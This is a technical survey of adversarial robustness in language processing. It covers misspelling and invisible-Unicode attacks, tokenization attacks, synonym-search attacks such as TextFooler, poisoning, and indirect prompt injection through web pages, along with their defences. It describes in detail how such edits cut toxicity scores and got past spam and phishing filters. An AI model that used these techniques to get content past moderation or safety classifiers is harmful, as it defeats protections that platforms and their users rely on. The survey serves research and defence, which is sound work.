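# Adversarial robustness of language processing systems, from training data to final output

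## What an adversarial text is and where it can enter a system

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to cause errors. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, the input is text, and the alteration can be as small as one letter. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a copy of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, that had been trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model correctly labelled the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative. When an attack program changed "film" to "films", the model labelled it positive, although a person would read the same complaint in both versions.

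The altered review is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed so that a model errs even though the correct answer stays the same. The added "s" is the perturbation, and BERT is the victim model.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, traces adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues produced them for neural networks that classify images, and coined the name. In 2017 Jia and Liang attacked question-answering systems by adding a distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) credits them with the first attack on a neural network for text. People with a motive to use such methods include spammers, malware authors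 who face a language-based detector, and loan applicants whose files a model sorts (*Robust Natural Language Processing*, 2022).

### The stages a text passes through

*Robust Natural Language Processing* describes a typical system as a pipeline that prepares the raw text, turns it into numbers, and then runs a model on those numbers. Attackers can intervene at each step, and also before the first one.

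**Data collection and training.** Developers gather labelled examples, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make its predictions match the labels. Anyone who can add examples can plant harmful ones, an attack called poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for attacks that alter the labels, the training code, or the parameters of a ready-made model that somebody else will download.

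Software may clean a text by stripping formatting, converting capitals or correcting spelling. Cleaning can undo an attack, for example when a spell-checker corrects a word the attacker misspelled, so attackers look for edits that survive it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) reports one that takes very little effort, in which adding extra full stops and spaces lowered the scores that Google's Perspective service gave to toxic comments.

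**Tokenization.** A tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary to split text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes. A common word usually has its own entry, but a misspelling of it may not, in which case the tokenizer breaks it into smaller pieces. Swapping one letter can therefore give the model a quite different sequence of tokens.

**Embedding.** The system next replaces each token with a vector. The simplest kind, called one-hot, is as long as the vocabulary and holds a single 1 among zeros, so every word is equally far from every other. An embedding is a much shorter vector of learned numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. An attacker outside the system can choose the tokens that select these vectors but can't edit the vectors themselves. The attacker can still use the vectors as a thesaurus, taking a word's nearest neighbours as candidates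 to replace it.

**The model.** BERT and today's large language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of other tokens. In the review above, for example, some of the vector for "skip" is mixed into the vector for "film". A change to one token can therefore shift the vectors of many others. Experiments in this field also use two older designs. Convolutional networks detect short patterns of adjacent words, and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, process a text word by word.

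**Output.** A classifier gives each label a score and reports the label with the highest. Attackers rarely edit the output, but they learn from it, because the scores show how close a text is to the border between two labels. Errors are harder to define for systems that generate text. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) points out that there is no reliable measure of whether one open-ended answer is as good as another.

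**Retrieval and tools.** Many newer systems fetch documents and place them in the model's input next to the user's question, and some let the model browse the web or run commands. An attacker can then hide instructions in a web page, which reach the model when it opens the page. This attack, known as indirect prompt injection, requires no access to the conversation. Attackers can also target the programs that choose the documents. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes passages with inserted text that retrievers, rerankers (which put search results in order) and language models acting as judges wrongly rated as relevant. It argues that attacks on all these components share a structure with the older attacks on classifiers, though researchers have mostly studied them separately.

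### A formal definition

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the model as a function F from texts to labels. A text X′ is a valid adversarial example for the original X if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε.

Sim is a function that gives two texts a similarity between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest similarity that the researcher accepts. In their own attack, TextFooler, a separate network turns each text into a vector, and Sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors p and q:

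cos(p, q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² · √Σ qᵢ²).

One review complained about characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed an LSTM's classification of the review.

The definition uses similarity to the original text in place of the correct label. It assumes that a sufficiently similar text has the same correct label, but this isn't always true. Deleting "not" from a review changes only one word but can reverse the review's meaning. A change can also preserve the meaning but alter the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the task is to tell modern from Shakespearean English. Researchers disagree about how often published attacks preserve meaning.

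Morris and colleagues therefore prefer a looser scheme, in which an attack must reach a goal and satisfy whatever constraints fit the situation. They group the constraints into those on meaning, grammar, character overlap, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Overlap is the easiest to compute. Levenshtein distance, for example, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, and it is 1 for "film" and "films". The goal can also vary. An attack on a translation system may aim to change every word of the translation, whereas F(X′) ≠ F(X) only requires the output to differ in some way.

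### Why text differs from images

For an image, x is a list of pixel values and the attacker adds a small number to each. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

J is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the attacker moves each pixel by ε in that direction. When ε is small, the original and altered pictures look identical.

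Methods like this do not work directly on words. There is no word one hundredth of the way from "film" to "movie", and moving the embedding of "film" slightly along the gradient usually produces a vector that matches no word. (Stored pixels are also whole numbers, from 0 to 255, but the steps are fine enough to ignore.) The attacker therefore has to search among whole-word substitutions, and the possibilities multiply. If five words in a sentence can each stay as they are or be replaced by any of 50 others, there are 51⁵ possible texts, about 345 million.

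The second difference is that changes to a text are usually visible. Morris and colleagues observe that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. This is true for a machine, which receives different character codes unless the cleaning step erases the difference, but slightly too strong for human readers, because some characters with different codes look alike on a screen. Most perturbations are still easy to see, so an attack has to rely on readers not minding them. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page from the documentation of an open-source library of attacks, groups attacks by the kind of similarity they try to preserve. Some keep the text looking almost the same, usually with typing errors, and others aim to keep its meaning, usually with synonyms.

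### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and any defence. Few real attackers know that much, but assuming they do tests a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only send texts and see the replies, so it matters a great deal what form the replies take. If swapping a word lowers the score for "negative" from 0.95 to 0.80, an attacker who sees scores knows that the swap helped and keeps it, while one who sees only labels gets "negative" both times and learns almost nothing. TextFooler assumes the attacker can see scores, but other attacks need only labels, including a well-known method for images that takes random steps along the border between two labels.

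Some attackers build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and send the results to the real target, which they don't query during the search. This works when adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint this way, according to Vassilev and colleagues. However, transfer between text models is often weak. Jin and colleagues tested a convolutional network on film reviews that TextFooler had altered until BERT misclassified them, and the network still labelled 84.1% of them correctly.

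*WADBERT* (2026) compares the two kinds of access on a BERT-based detector that inspects web requests for signs of hacking. Across five attacks and two datasets, the detector's accuracy under attack ranged from 63.23% to 83.92%. The only white-box attack, which used gradients to decide which words to replace first, had the highest success rate on both datasets. The attacks also differ in how they choose replacements, so access may not explain the whole gap. *WADBERT* acknowledges that a high similarity score does not guarantee that an altered request is still valid or harmful.

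Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label. The two are the same when a review can only be positive or negative, but for a news classifier with four topics, the targeted attack is harder. Finally, poisoning happens during training, while the attacks in the examples above, which security researchers call evasion, happen when the model is in use.

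### Noise, unfamiliar data and deliberate attack

Models also err when nobody is attacking them, and the word "robustness" covers those failures as well. Wang and colleagues put them all in one formula. A model f learns from data with distribution D and then faces data with a different distribution D′; its robust accuracy is

E₍ₓ′,ᵧ′₎∼D′ [f(x′) = y′],

the share of texts from D′ that it labels correctly. What separates the kinds of robustness is where D′ comes from. For a film-review classifier it might be reviews with ordinary typing slips, or reviews in another dialect or from a new website. In the adversarial case somebody picks, for each text, the altered version that does the most damage. If S(x) is the search space around x, the quantity of interest is

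E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [min over x′ in S(x) of 1{f(x′) = y}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A text counts only if the model gets every allowed version of it right. Practical attacks try a small part of S(x), so the accuracy they measure is an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack can lower it without any change to the model.

Tests that use a fixed list of edits are closer to noise than to a deliberate attack. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses this kind of test in its text experiment, applying surface changes chosen in advance without searching for the most damaging edits. A model that passes may still fail against an attacker who does search for them.

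Whether progress on one kind of robustness helps with the others is mostly an open question for text. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that resistance to worst-case changes of a given Euclidean size provably brings resistance to random noise. That guarantee relies on a Euclidean distance, which raw text lacks. The evidence on natural shifts is discouraging even for images. Wang and colleagues cite work by Taori and colleagues in which robustness to synthetic changes gave little or no protection against natural ones. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) likewise finds a gap between adversarial tests and realistic tests on unfamiliar data.

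### Measuring an attack

Suppose that a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack program leaves the other 100 alone, since the model already gets them wrong, and works through the 900. It flips 720 of them. The model is still right on 180 texts, so accuracy under attack is 180/1,000, or 18%. The attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%. The three figures are linked:

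accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Both of the last two measures are worth reporting because they have different denominators. A classifier with 60% clean accuracy, against which the attack succeeds 70% of the time, also ends at 18%. Accuracy under attack alone would make the two models look equally robust, even though the second started with lower accuracy and resisted a larger share of the attempts.

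The fourth common measure is the query count, the number of times the attack program queries the victim model for each text. The table lists the invented case alongside published ones. For the rows from Jin and colleagues, the formula gives the success rate from the other two figures.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 18% | 80% | – |
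| LSTM, film reviews, misspellings (TextAttack) | 78.5% | 14.5% | 81.5% | 32.7 |
| BERT, one-sentence film reviews, synonyms (Jin and colleagues) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 166 |
| BERT, long film reviews, synonyms (Jin and colleagues) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 1,134 |
| BERT, fake news articles, synonyms (Jin and colleagues) | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 4,403 |

The TextAttack row comes from only 200 texts. The model got 157 of them right before the attack and got 128 of those wrong after it. In the three rows for BERT, the average text length increases from 20 words to 215 and then 885, and the number of queries increases with it.

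An attack's success rate means little unless we also know how many queries it needed and how much it changed the text. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) tests GAversary, an attack that evolves altered texts over many generations and keeps the most damaging. GAversary cut accuracy heavily, but it changed the texts slightly more than competing attacks did and needed almost twice as many queries as BAE, an older attack that uses BERT to generate replacement words. The extra queries matter little to a developer testing a model offline, but they could make the attack infeasible against a live service that limits requests.

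## Misspellings, look-alike characters and tokenization

Many language models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a similar method. BPE starts with single characters as tokens. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. As a result, the vocabulary contains common words but not most misspellings.

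*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy vocabulary that contains the 26 letters, "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". A tokenizer that always takes the longest entry that fits turns "revolution" into one token. If someone deletes the "i", no entry longer than two letters fits, so "revoluton" becomes seven tokens: re, v, ol, u, t, o, n. The edit removes only one of the ten letters, but the two tokenizations share no tokens.

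The model then looks up seven embeddings instead of one. Training shaped the vector for "revolution" on every text that contained the word, whereas the vector for "u" contains very little information about revolutions. The attention layers have to reassemble the word from its pieces, and they have had much less training on this. Some older models have only whole words in their vocabulary. They replace "revoluton" with the same unknown-word token they use for every string outside the vocabulary, which removes the word from their input.

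### Typing errors

DeepWordBug (2018) and TextBugger (2019) are two early programs that look for damaging edits of this kind. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), a survey, lists the edits each can make. DeepWordBug swaps two neighbouring letters, or replaces, deletes or inserts a single letter. TextBugger can delete or swap letters, put a space inside a word, replace a letter with a similar-looking symbol, or replace the whole word with one of similar meaning.

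Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured how much harm a single well-chosen typing error can do. Their models labelled one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could swap, delete or insert letters, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. It could not change the first or last letter of a word, because psychological studies had found that people can read words whose inner letters are scrambled. It also could not edit words of fewer than four letters. The attack program tried every allowed edit until one changed the prediction. For two-letter attacks, it kept the edit that lowered the model's confidence most, then tried combining it with each allowed second edit. This is much faster than testing all pairs, but it can miss the most damaging pair.

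One edit cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits cut it to 24.6%, about half of what random guessing would achieve. People could still recognize the sentiment of the edited reviews. Of 50 reviews whose classification the attack had flipped, 48 still expressed the original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

Insertions did more damage than swaps, leaving BERT at 46.2%, compared with 64.1% for swaps, probably because there are many more possible insertions. "Beautiful" has six pairs of adjacent inner letters to swap, but eight gaps that can each take any of 26 letters, which gives about 200 insertions.

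The same reasoning explains which models lost the most accuracy. Under a one-letter attack, an LSTM that read whole words lost 20.6 percentage points, one that read single characters lost 37.7, and BERT, which reads pieces of words, lost 44.5. The first model lost least even though the other two still receive most of the misspelt word. Nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" gives the whole-word model the same unknown-word token, so the attacker has only one real option. The other two receive a different input for each misspelling, so the attacker can pick the most damaging one.

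Typing errors can be much less harmful when nobody has searched for the most damaging ones. *Evasion Attacks* tested a spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, that labelled 98.75% of ordinary messages correctly. It changed a few spam messages in fixed ways, first with spellings such as "netw0rk cust0mer", then by adding stray spaces and finally the words "Thanks for your time." None of the changes got a spam message past the filter. This was a small student-level study, and spam contains many clues besides the edited words, so the lack of a search may not be the only reason for the difference.

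### Changes that readers cannot see

A reader can spot a typing error, but Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, permits changes that leave the text on the screen looking the same. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds:

- Homoglyphs are different characters that look alike, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". If the vocabulary lacks the substitute, the model gets an unknown token. If the vocabulary has it, the model gets a rarer token with a less well-trained vector.
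- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen but can split a word in two for the tokenizer. *Fall of Giants* (2021) counts 24 characters of zero width that an attacker could use. In 2018 phishers placed some of them inside malicious links to get past the security checks in Microsoft's Office 365.
- Reordering characters exist so that Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left, can appear in the same line as English. With them an attacker can store the digits 4321 and have the screen display 1234. The model reads the stored order.
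- Deletion characters include the backspace. A letter followed by a backspace vanishes from the screen, but the model receives both. These are harder to use in practice, because copying text from a screen usually leaves the deleted characters behind, so the attacker has to submit the encoded text directly.

Boucher and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients, to decide where to put the characters. The search begins with 32 random alterations of a text, combines them to make new ones, and keeps a new one if it does at least as much damage as the one it would replace. After at most ten rounds, or roughly 350 queries, it returns the most damaging alteration found.

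The sentence "You are a coward and a fool" originally got a toxicity score of 96.8%. Adding five hidden letters, each followed by a backspace, lowered the score to 8.2%. Over 250 toxic sentences, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's open-source toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Targeted attacks also worked, including against a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With five changes, the attacker got the label of their choice in up to 80.0% of attempts, compared with about a third with no changes.

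An attacker who saw only the label, without any scores, still succeeded in up to 79.6% of attempts. Label-only attacks are usually much harder, but here single changes were probably damaging enough that the attacker hardly needed the scores.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, including IBM's classifier. Boucher and colleagues think that either the tokenizers discarded these characters or the training data already contained them. The outcome of such an attack can therefore depend on a detail of the tokenizer unrelated to how well the model understands language. With ten changes allowed, hidden changes succeeded about as often against RoBERTa as the visible changes made by DeepWordBug and TextBugger. The advantage of hidden changes is that a human moderator sees nothing wrong, so an attacker can keep adding more.

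### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

The obvious remedy for three of the four kinds is to make the stored text match what appears on the screen. A program can strip invisible characters, carry out deletions, and put reordered text into its displayed order. Boucher and colleagues recommend all of these steps but did not measure how well they work. Some applications need the invisible characters, so their tokenizers must include them in the vocabulary.

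Homoglyphs are harder to handle because somebody has to decide which characters count as the same. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of confusable characters, which could serve as a starting point. But a rule that always turns the Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a" would corrupt Russian text, so the program has to check the surrounding letters.

Boucher and colleagues tested a cruder defense against all four kinds of attack. They converted the text to an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the model received only what a person would see. On a translation model, this stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most homoglyph attacks. But the OCR program sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the model's score on unaltered sentences by 6.2% on BLEU, a measure that compares a translation with a human one. The loss might be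 different for a classifier.

OCR does not correct ordinary misspellings, because the text on the screen is misspelled too. A spell-checker can catch some of them. Pruthi and colleagues put After the Deadline, an open-source checker that takes context into account, in front of BERT, and accuracy under a one-letter attack rose from 45.8% to 67.0%. For the LSTM that read whole words, however, the checker lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 55.8%. A wrong correction replaces a misspelling with a real word, which may mislead the classifier more than an unknown-word token would.

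Pruthi and colleagues' own defence is a small neural network meant to recognize each word before it reaches the classifier. The network receives each word's first letter, last letter and a count of each letter in between, without their order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" give it the same input. It processes the sentence in both directions so that it can use context, and picks each word from a vocabulary of 10,000. They trained it on film reviews to which they had added misspellings.

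When the network finds no match for a string, the system needs a fallback. Pruthi and colleagues compared three: passing the string through unchanged, using a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and inserting a neutral word such as "a". The second network made the most accurate corrections, but the neutral word gave the best protection.

To explain this, they introduced a quantity called sensitivity. Take a sentence s with n possible misspellings, and let u be the number of different inputs that reach the classifier once the recognizer has processed them all. Then

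sensitivity = Eₛ[u / n],

the average of that ratio over sentences. If 200 misspellings of a word lead to 60 different outputs, the ratio is 0.3, and the attacker can choose among 60 inputs. The neutral word merges all the unrecognized strings into one, which leaves fewer to choose from.

| BERT with | Words misread | Sensitivity | No attack | One letter | Two letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
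| Adversarial training | – | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell-checker | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, string unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer, second network | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

With the neutral word, accuracy was 88.3% with or without swaps, as expected, because the network ignores the order of a word's inner letters. Clean accuracy fell by 2 points. It fell further on a second task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the system replaced correctly spelt names that it did not know. Passing unrecognized strings through unchanged worked better on that task. It did not reduce clean accuracy, and it kept accuracy at 81.5% under a two-letter attack that reduced plain BERT's accuracy to 31.0%.

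The recognizer was trained on the same four kinds of edit that the attacker used, so the 75% applies to an attack the defender had anticipated. We can't tell from these experiments how it would handle a changed first letter or a Cyrillic look-alike.

Adversarial training barely helped in this test, because the models learned the misspellings they had seen but failed on misspellings of other words. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a variant that adds no misspelt examples to the data. Zhou and colleagues (2020) used this variant for a model that finds names in text. They trained the model against small input changes computed from its loss.

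### Models that read characters or bytes

Another option is to drop the subword vocabulary. If a model takes characters as input, "revoluton" is the same sequence as "revolution" with one item missing. A byte model takes the numbers a computer uses to store those characters, so it needs only 256 entries to represent any text. Both methods produce longer sequences. A ten-letter word that used to be one token becomes ten, and attention compares every token with every other, so a sequence five times as long needs 25 times as many comparisons.

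Pruthi and colleagues' results show that processing text character by character doesn't by itself protect a model. The accuracy of their character-level LSTM fell from 70.3% to 32.6% under a one-letter attack and to 14.0% under a two-letter one, the lowest figures of any model they tried. But it was a small network trained on a few thousand film reviews. A large model trained on billions of words, many of them misspelt, might do much better, though this experiment can't show whether it would. Processing text as bytes doesn't remove the Unicode problem either. In UTF-8, a Latin "a" takes one byte, a Cyrillic "а" takes two and a zero-width space takes three, so a byte-level model's input includes every hidden change.

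### Training on random segmentations

Steger and colleagues keep the subword vocabulary and change the training. They study an attacker who changes how a string is divided into tokens but not the string itself. The toy vocabulary allows nine ways to split "revolution", from the whole word down to ten single letters. The tokenizer always produces the same one, called the canonical tokenization. An ordinary model trains only on that one, so it isn't trained to recognize the other eight as the same word.

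This attack requires passing tokens directly to the model, which anyone running an open model can do. Someone who can only send text to a service cannot carry it out, because the service's own tokenizer splits the text. The threat is therefore narrower than misspelling, but it isolates one effect of misspelling, which is that the model has to recognize a familiar word in unfamiliar pieces.

The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the attack, which comes from Geh and colleagues (2025), searches step by step. The task is a multiple-choice question with correct answer y. For a segmentation v of the question, let z_c(v) be the probability that the model gives to answer c. The attacker wants to maximize

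max over c ≠ y of z_c(v) − z_y(v),

the lead of the best wrong answer over the right one. Starting from the canonical tokenization, the program looks at all segmentations within a small edit distance, moves to the one with the highest value, and repeats until no neighbour is better or it reaches a limit on the number of steps. It needs the model's probabilities but no gradients.

The defence is to train the model on many segmentations of each text, and Steger and colleagues compare several ways to sample them. Stochastok, which Sims and colleagues published in 2026, picks a token at random, splits it into two smaller tokens from the vocabulary, and repeats. It cannot produce every segmentation. If the vocabulary also contained "vol", then re + vol + ution would be a valid way to write "revolution", but no series of two-way splits could produce it, because neither "revol" nor "volution" is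 a token. Steger and colleagues add two methods that can produce such segmentations. Stochastok-Uni decides how many cuts each token gets, then chooses uniformly at random among all the ways to make them. Uniform-K chooses uniformly at random among all segmentations of the whole input with a given number of changes, and it can also form tokens that cross the original token boundaries.

The main experiments use a Llama model from Meta with one billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The training set had 10,000 questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most b's or ends in "o", and each question appeared in ten random segmentations. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of test questions correctly. Segmenting the questions randomly, with no search, lowered accuracy by 29.8 points. The attack lowered it to 6.1%, far below the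 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning with Uniform-K instead raised accuracy under attack to 69.6%. Clean accuracy with Uniform-K stayed between 93.8% and 96.2% at the three levels of randomness tested, and the defence adds no computation when the model is in use.

Steger and colleagues attribute much of the gain to sampling segmentations evenly, but an experiment in their appendix suggests that it came from reaching more segmentations. They modified Stochastok to reach more segmentations while still favouring some over others, and restricted Stochastok-Uni to sampling evenly from those the original Stochastok could reach. All the methods did about equally well under the standard attack. Under stronger attacks, which started from a random segmentation or searched a wider neighbourhood, the methods that could reach more segmentations were more robust, and sampling evenly made no significant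 difference by itself.

They also give a theoretical bound for a transformer with one layer. If two token sequences differ in k positions, their one-hot matrices differ in k columns. Each of those columns has length √2, so the whole difference is at most √(2k). Multiplying by the norm of the embedding matrix W, and by constants for the remaining layers, gives

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k,

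where γ limits how far the output can move, d is the length of an embedding, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the weights of the attention and output layers. By this formula the possible damage grows with the square root of the number of changed tokens. However, the proof treats each change as one token replacing another in a sequence of fixed length. Splitting a token makes the sequence longer and shifts everything after it, so the bound does not strictly cover the attack it is meant to describe. More direct support comes from a measurement inside the Llama model. After training on random segmentations, different ways of cutting the same word produced more similar vectors, especially in the deeper layers.

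Spelling questions are close to a worst case for this kind of change, because the answer depends on the letters inside a token. Steger and colleagues also gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama ten solved examples followed by a randomly segmented question. Its accuracy fell by 13.6 points on spelling questions and by between 1.9 and 7.4 points on six ordinary benchmarks of science and common sense. Randomly segmenting the solved examples as well recovered part of the loss on most of these tasks, without any training.

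Randomly segmenting text from the start of training makes a model perform worse. Steger and colleagues trained two versions of a 50-million-parameter model from scratch, one with canonical tokens and one with random splits. On canonical text, the model trained on random splits had a perplexity of 53.06, compared with 29.77 for the other. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) Its accuracy on a set of elementary science questions was 33.0%, compared with 37.8%. The researchers recommend introducing random splits during fine-tuning instead, when the developer can apply them to the question and leave the answer in canonical tokens.

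These two small models also took a test that included real typing errors, with ordinary tokenization. On questions with neighbouring-key typos, the model trained on random splits scored 41.5% and the other 29.3%. Those percentages match 17 and 12 correct answers out of 41, so the difference may be only five questions. On the whole test, which also covers abbreviations, contractions and search queries, training on random splits lowered accuracy slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%.

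## Searching for word replacements that change the prediction

If an attacker replaces words with synonyms, the model receives only correctly spelt, familiar words, so a spell-checker can't undo the attack and most other defences against misspellings no longer apply. But the attacker has to find the few replacements that change the prediction among a huge number that don't.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, the paper that introduced the library of that name, build every attack from four parts:

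- The goal function decides from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded, for example by producing any wrong label.
- The transformation generates altered versions of a text, for example by swapping a word for a synonym.
- The constraints reject versions that break the grammar or move too far from the original meaning.
- The search method decides which versions to try, and in what order.

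The transformation and the constraints together define the search space. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts attacks by the same four parts, which shows how much they have in common. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in their library, eight use the same basic search method and six take their replacements from the same kind of word vectors.

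Trying everything is out of the question. For a text of W words with T possible replacements each, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, put the number of altered texts at

(T + 1)^W − 1,

where the subtracted 1 stands for the unaltered text. For 20 words with 10 replacements each, this is about 6.7 × 10²⁰. At a million queries a second, an attacker would need some 21 million years to test them all. Practical attacks therefore take shortcuts, and when one of them fails, a successful replacement may still exist.

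### TextFooler, step by step

In an example from the library's paper, a BERT classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with a score of 99%. After TextFooler changed "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier rated the sentence negative with a score of 100%. The steps below follow Jin and colleagues' algorithm, but the scores in the first step and the rejected candidates are invented for illustration.

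1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word w in turn and records how far the score of the correct label Y falls: I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). If deleting "actor" lowers the positive score from 0.99 to 0.97, its importance is 0.02. If a deletion changes the predicted label, the program also adds the rise in the new label's score. Suppose that deleting "perfect" lowers the positive score to 0.40 and raises the negative score from 0.01 to 0.60. Its importance is then 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.18, and it goes to the top of the list. The program leaves out very common words such as "by" and "the".
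2. **Collect candidates.** It takes up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the vector for "perfect". Ordinary embeddings would be risky here, because "perfect" and "terrible" occur in similar contexts and so can have similar vectors. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
3. **Check the part of speech.** "Perfection" is a noun, so the program drops it. "Spotless" and "flawless" stay.
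4. **Compare the sentences.** A network called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns each altered sentence into a vector, and the program discards sentences that are too dissimilar.
5. **Choose.** The program sends the remaining versions to the victim model. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most and moves to the next word in the ranking.

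One replacement was enough in the example, but step 4 is ambiguous when an attack needs several. In the prose description, this step compares each candidate with the original text, but in the published pseudocode it uses the text as altered so far. Under the second reading, each replacement can pass the check while the text drifts further from the original.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on the one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, or about three in a 20-word review. In long reviews, it changed only 6.1% of the words.

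Jin and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed. When they chose the words at random and changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3%, so the attack's success seems to depend mostly on the ranking. Removing the sentence comparison made the attack stronger, lowering accuracy to 6.2% and the average number of queries from 166 to 131, but it also allowed worse replacements. In a review with the phrase "melrose place", the full algorithm changed "place" to "spot", while the version without the comparison changed it to "mise".

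### Beam, genetic and swarm search

TextFooler ranks the words once and tries to replace them in that order, although a word that hardly mattered at first may matter a lot after the first replacement. Plain greedy search avoids this problem by trying every replacement at every position, keeping the best one, and starting again from the new text. Beam search does the same but keeps the b best texts at each round, so it can still build on a promising second choice.

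PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and ranks the words to replace once. It computes each word's importance by multiplying two numbers: the change in score when an unknown-word token replaces the word, and the largest gain that any of its synonyms produces. A word that influences the model but has no useful synonym therefore ranks lower.

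Other attacks evolve many texts at once. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) start with 60 altered copies of the original. To make each copy, the program picks a word at random, finds its eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context. It then replaces the word with whichever of the four most raises the target label's score. The best copy survives into the next generation, and pairs of parents produce the rest. Copies with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and each word of a child comes at random from one parent or the other. The program then alters one more word in every child. It stops after at most 20 generations.

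This attack succeeded on 97% of long film reviews against an LSTM, changing 14.7% of the words on average. It succeeded 70% of the time on entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The entailment sentences averaged only nine words, and the attacker could change at most a quarter of the words. Sometimes replacing one word was enough. For example, the model correctly classified "A runner wants to head for the finish line" as following from a sentence about a runner in purple striving for the finish line, but when "racer" replaced "runner", it classified the two sentences as contradictory.

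In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), Zang, Qi and colleagues search with particle swarm optimization, a method inspired by flocks of birds. Their replacements come from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. A word may replace another of the same part of speech if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This yields more candidates than WordNet, which lists few synonyms for many words and none for most names.

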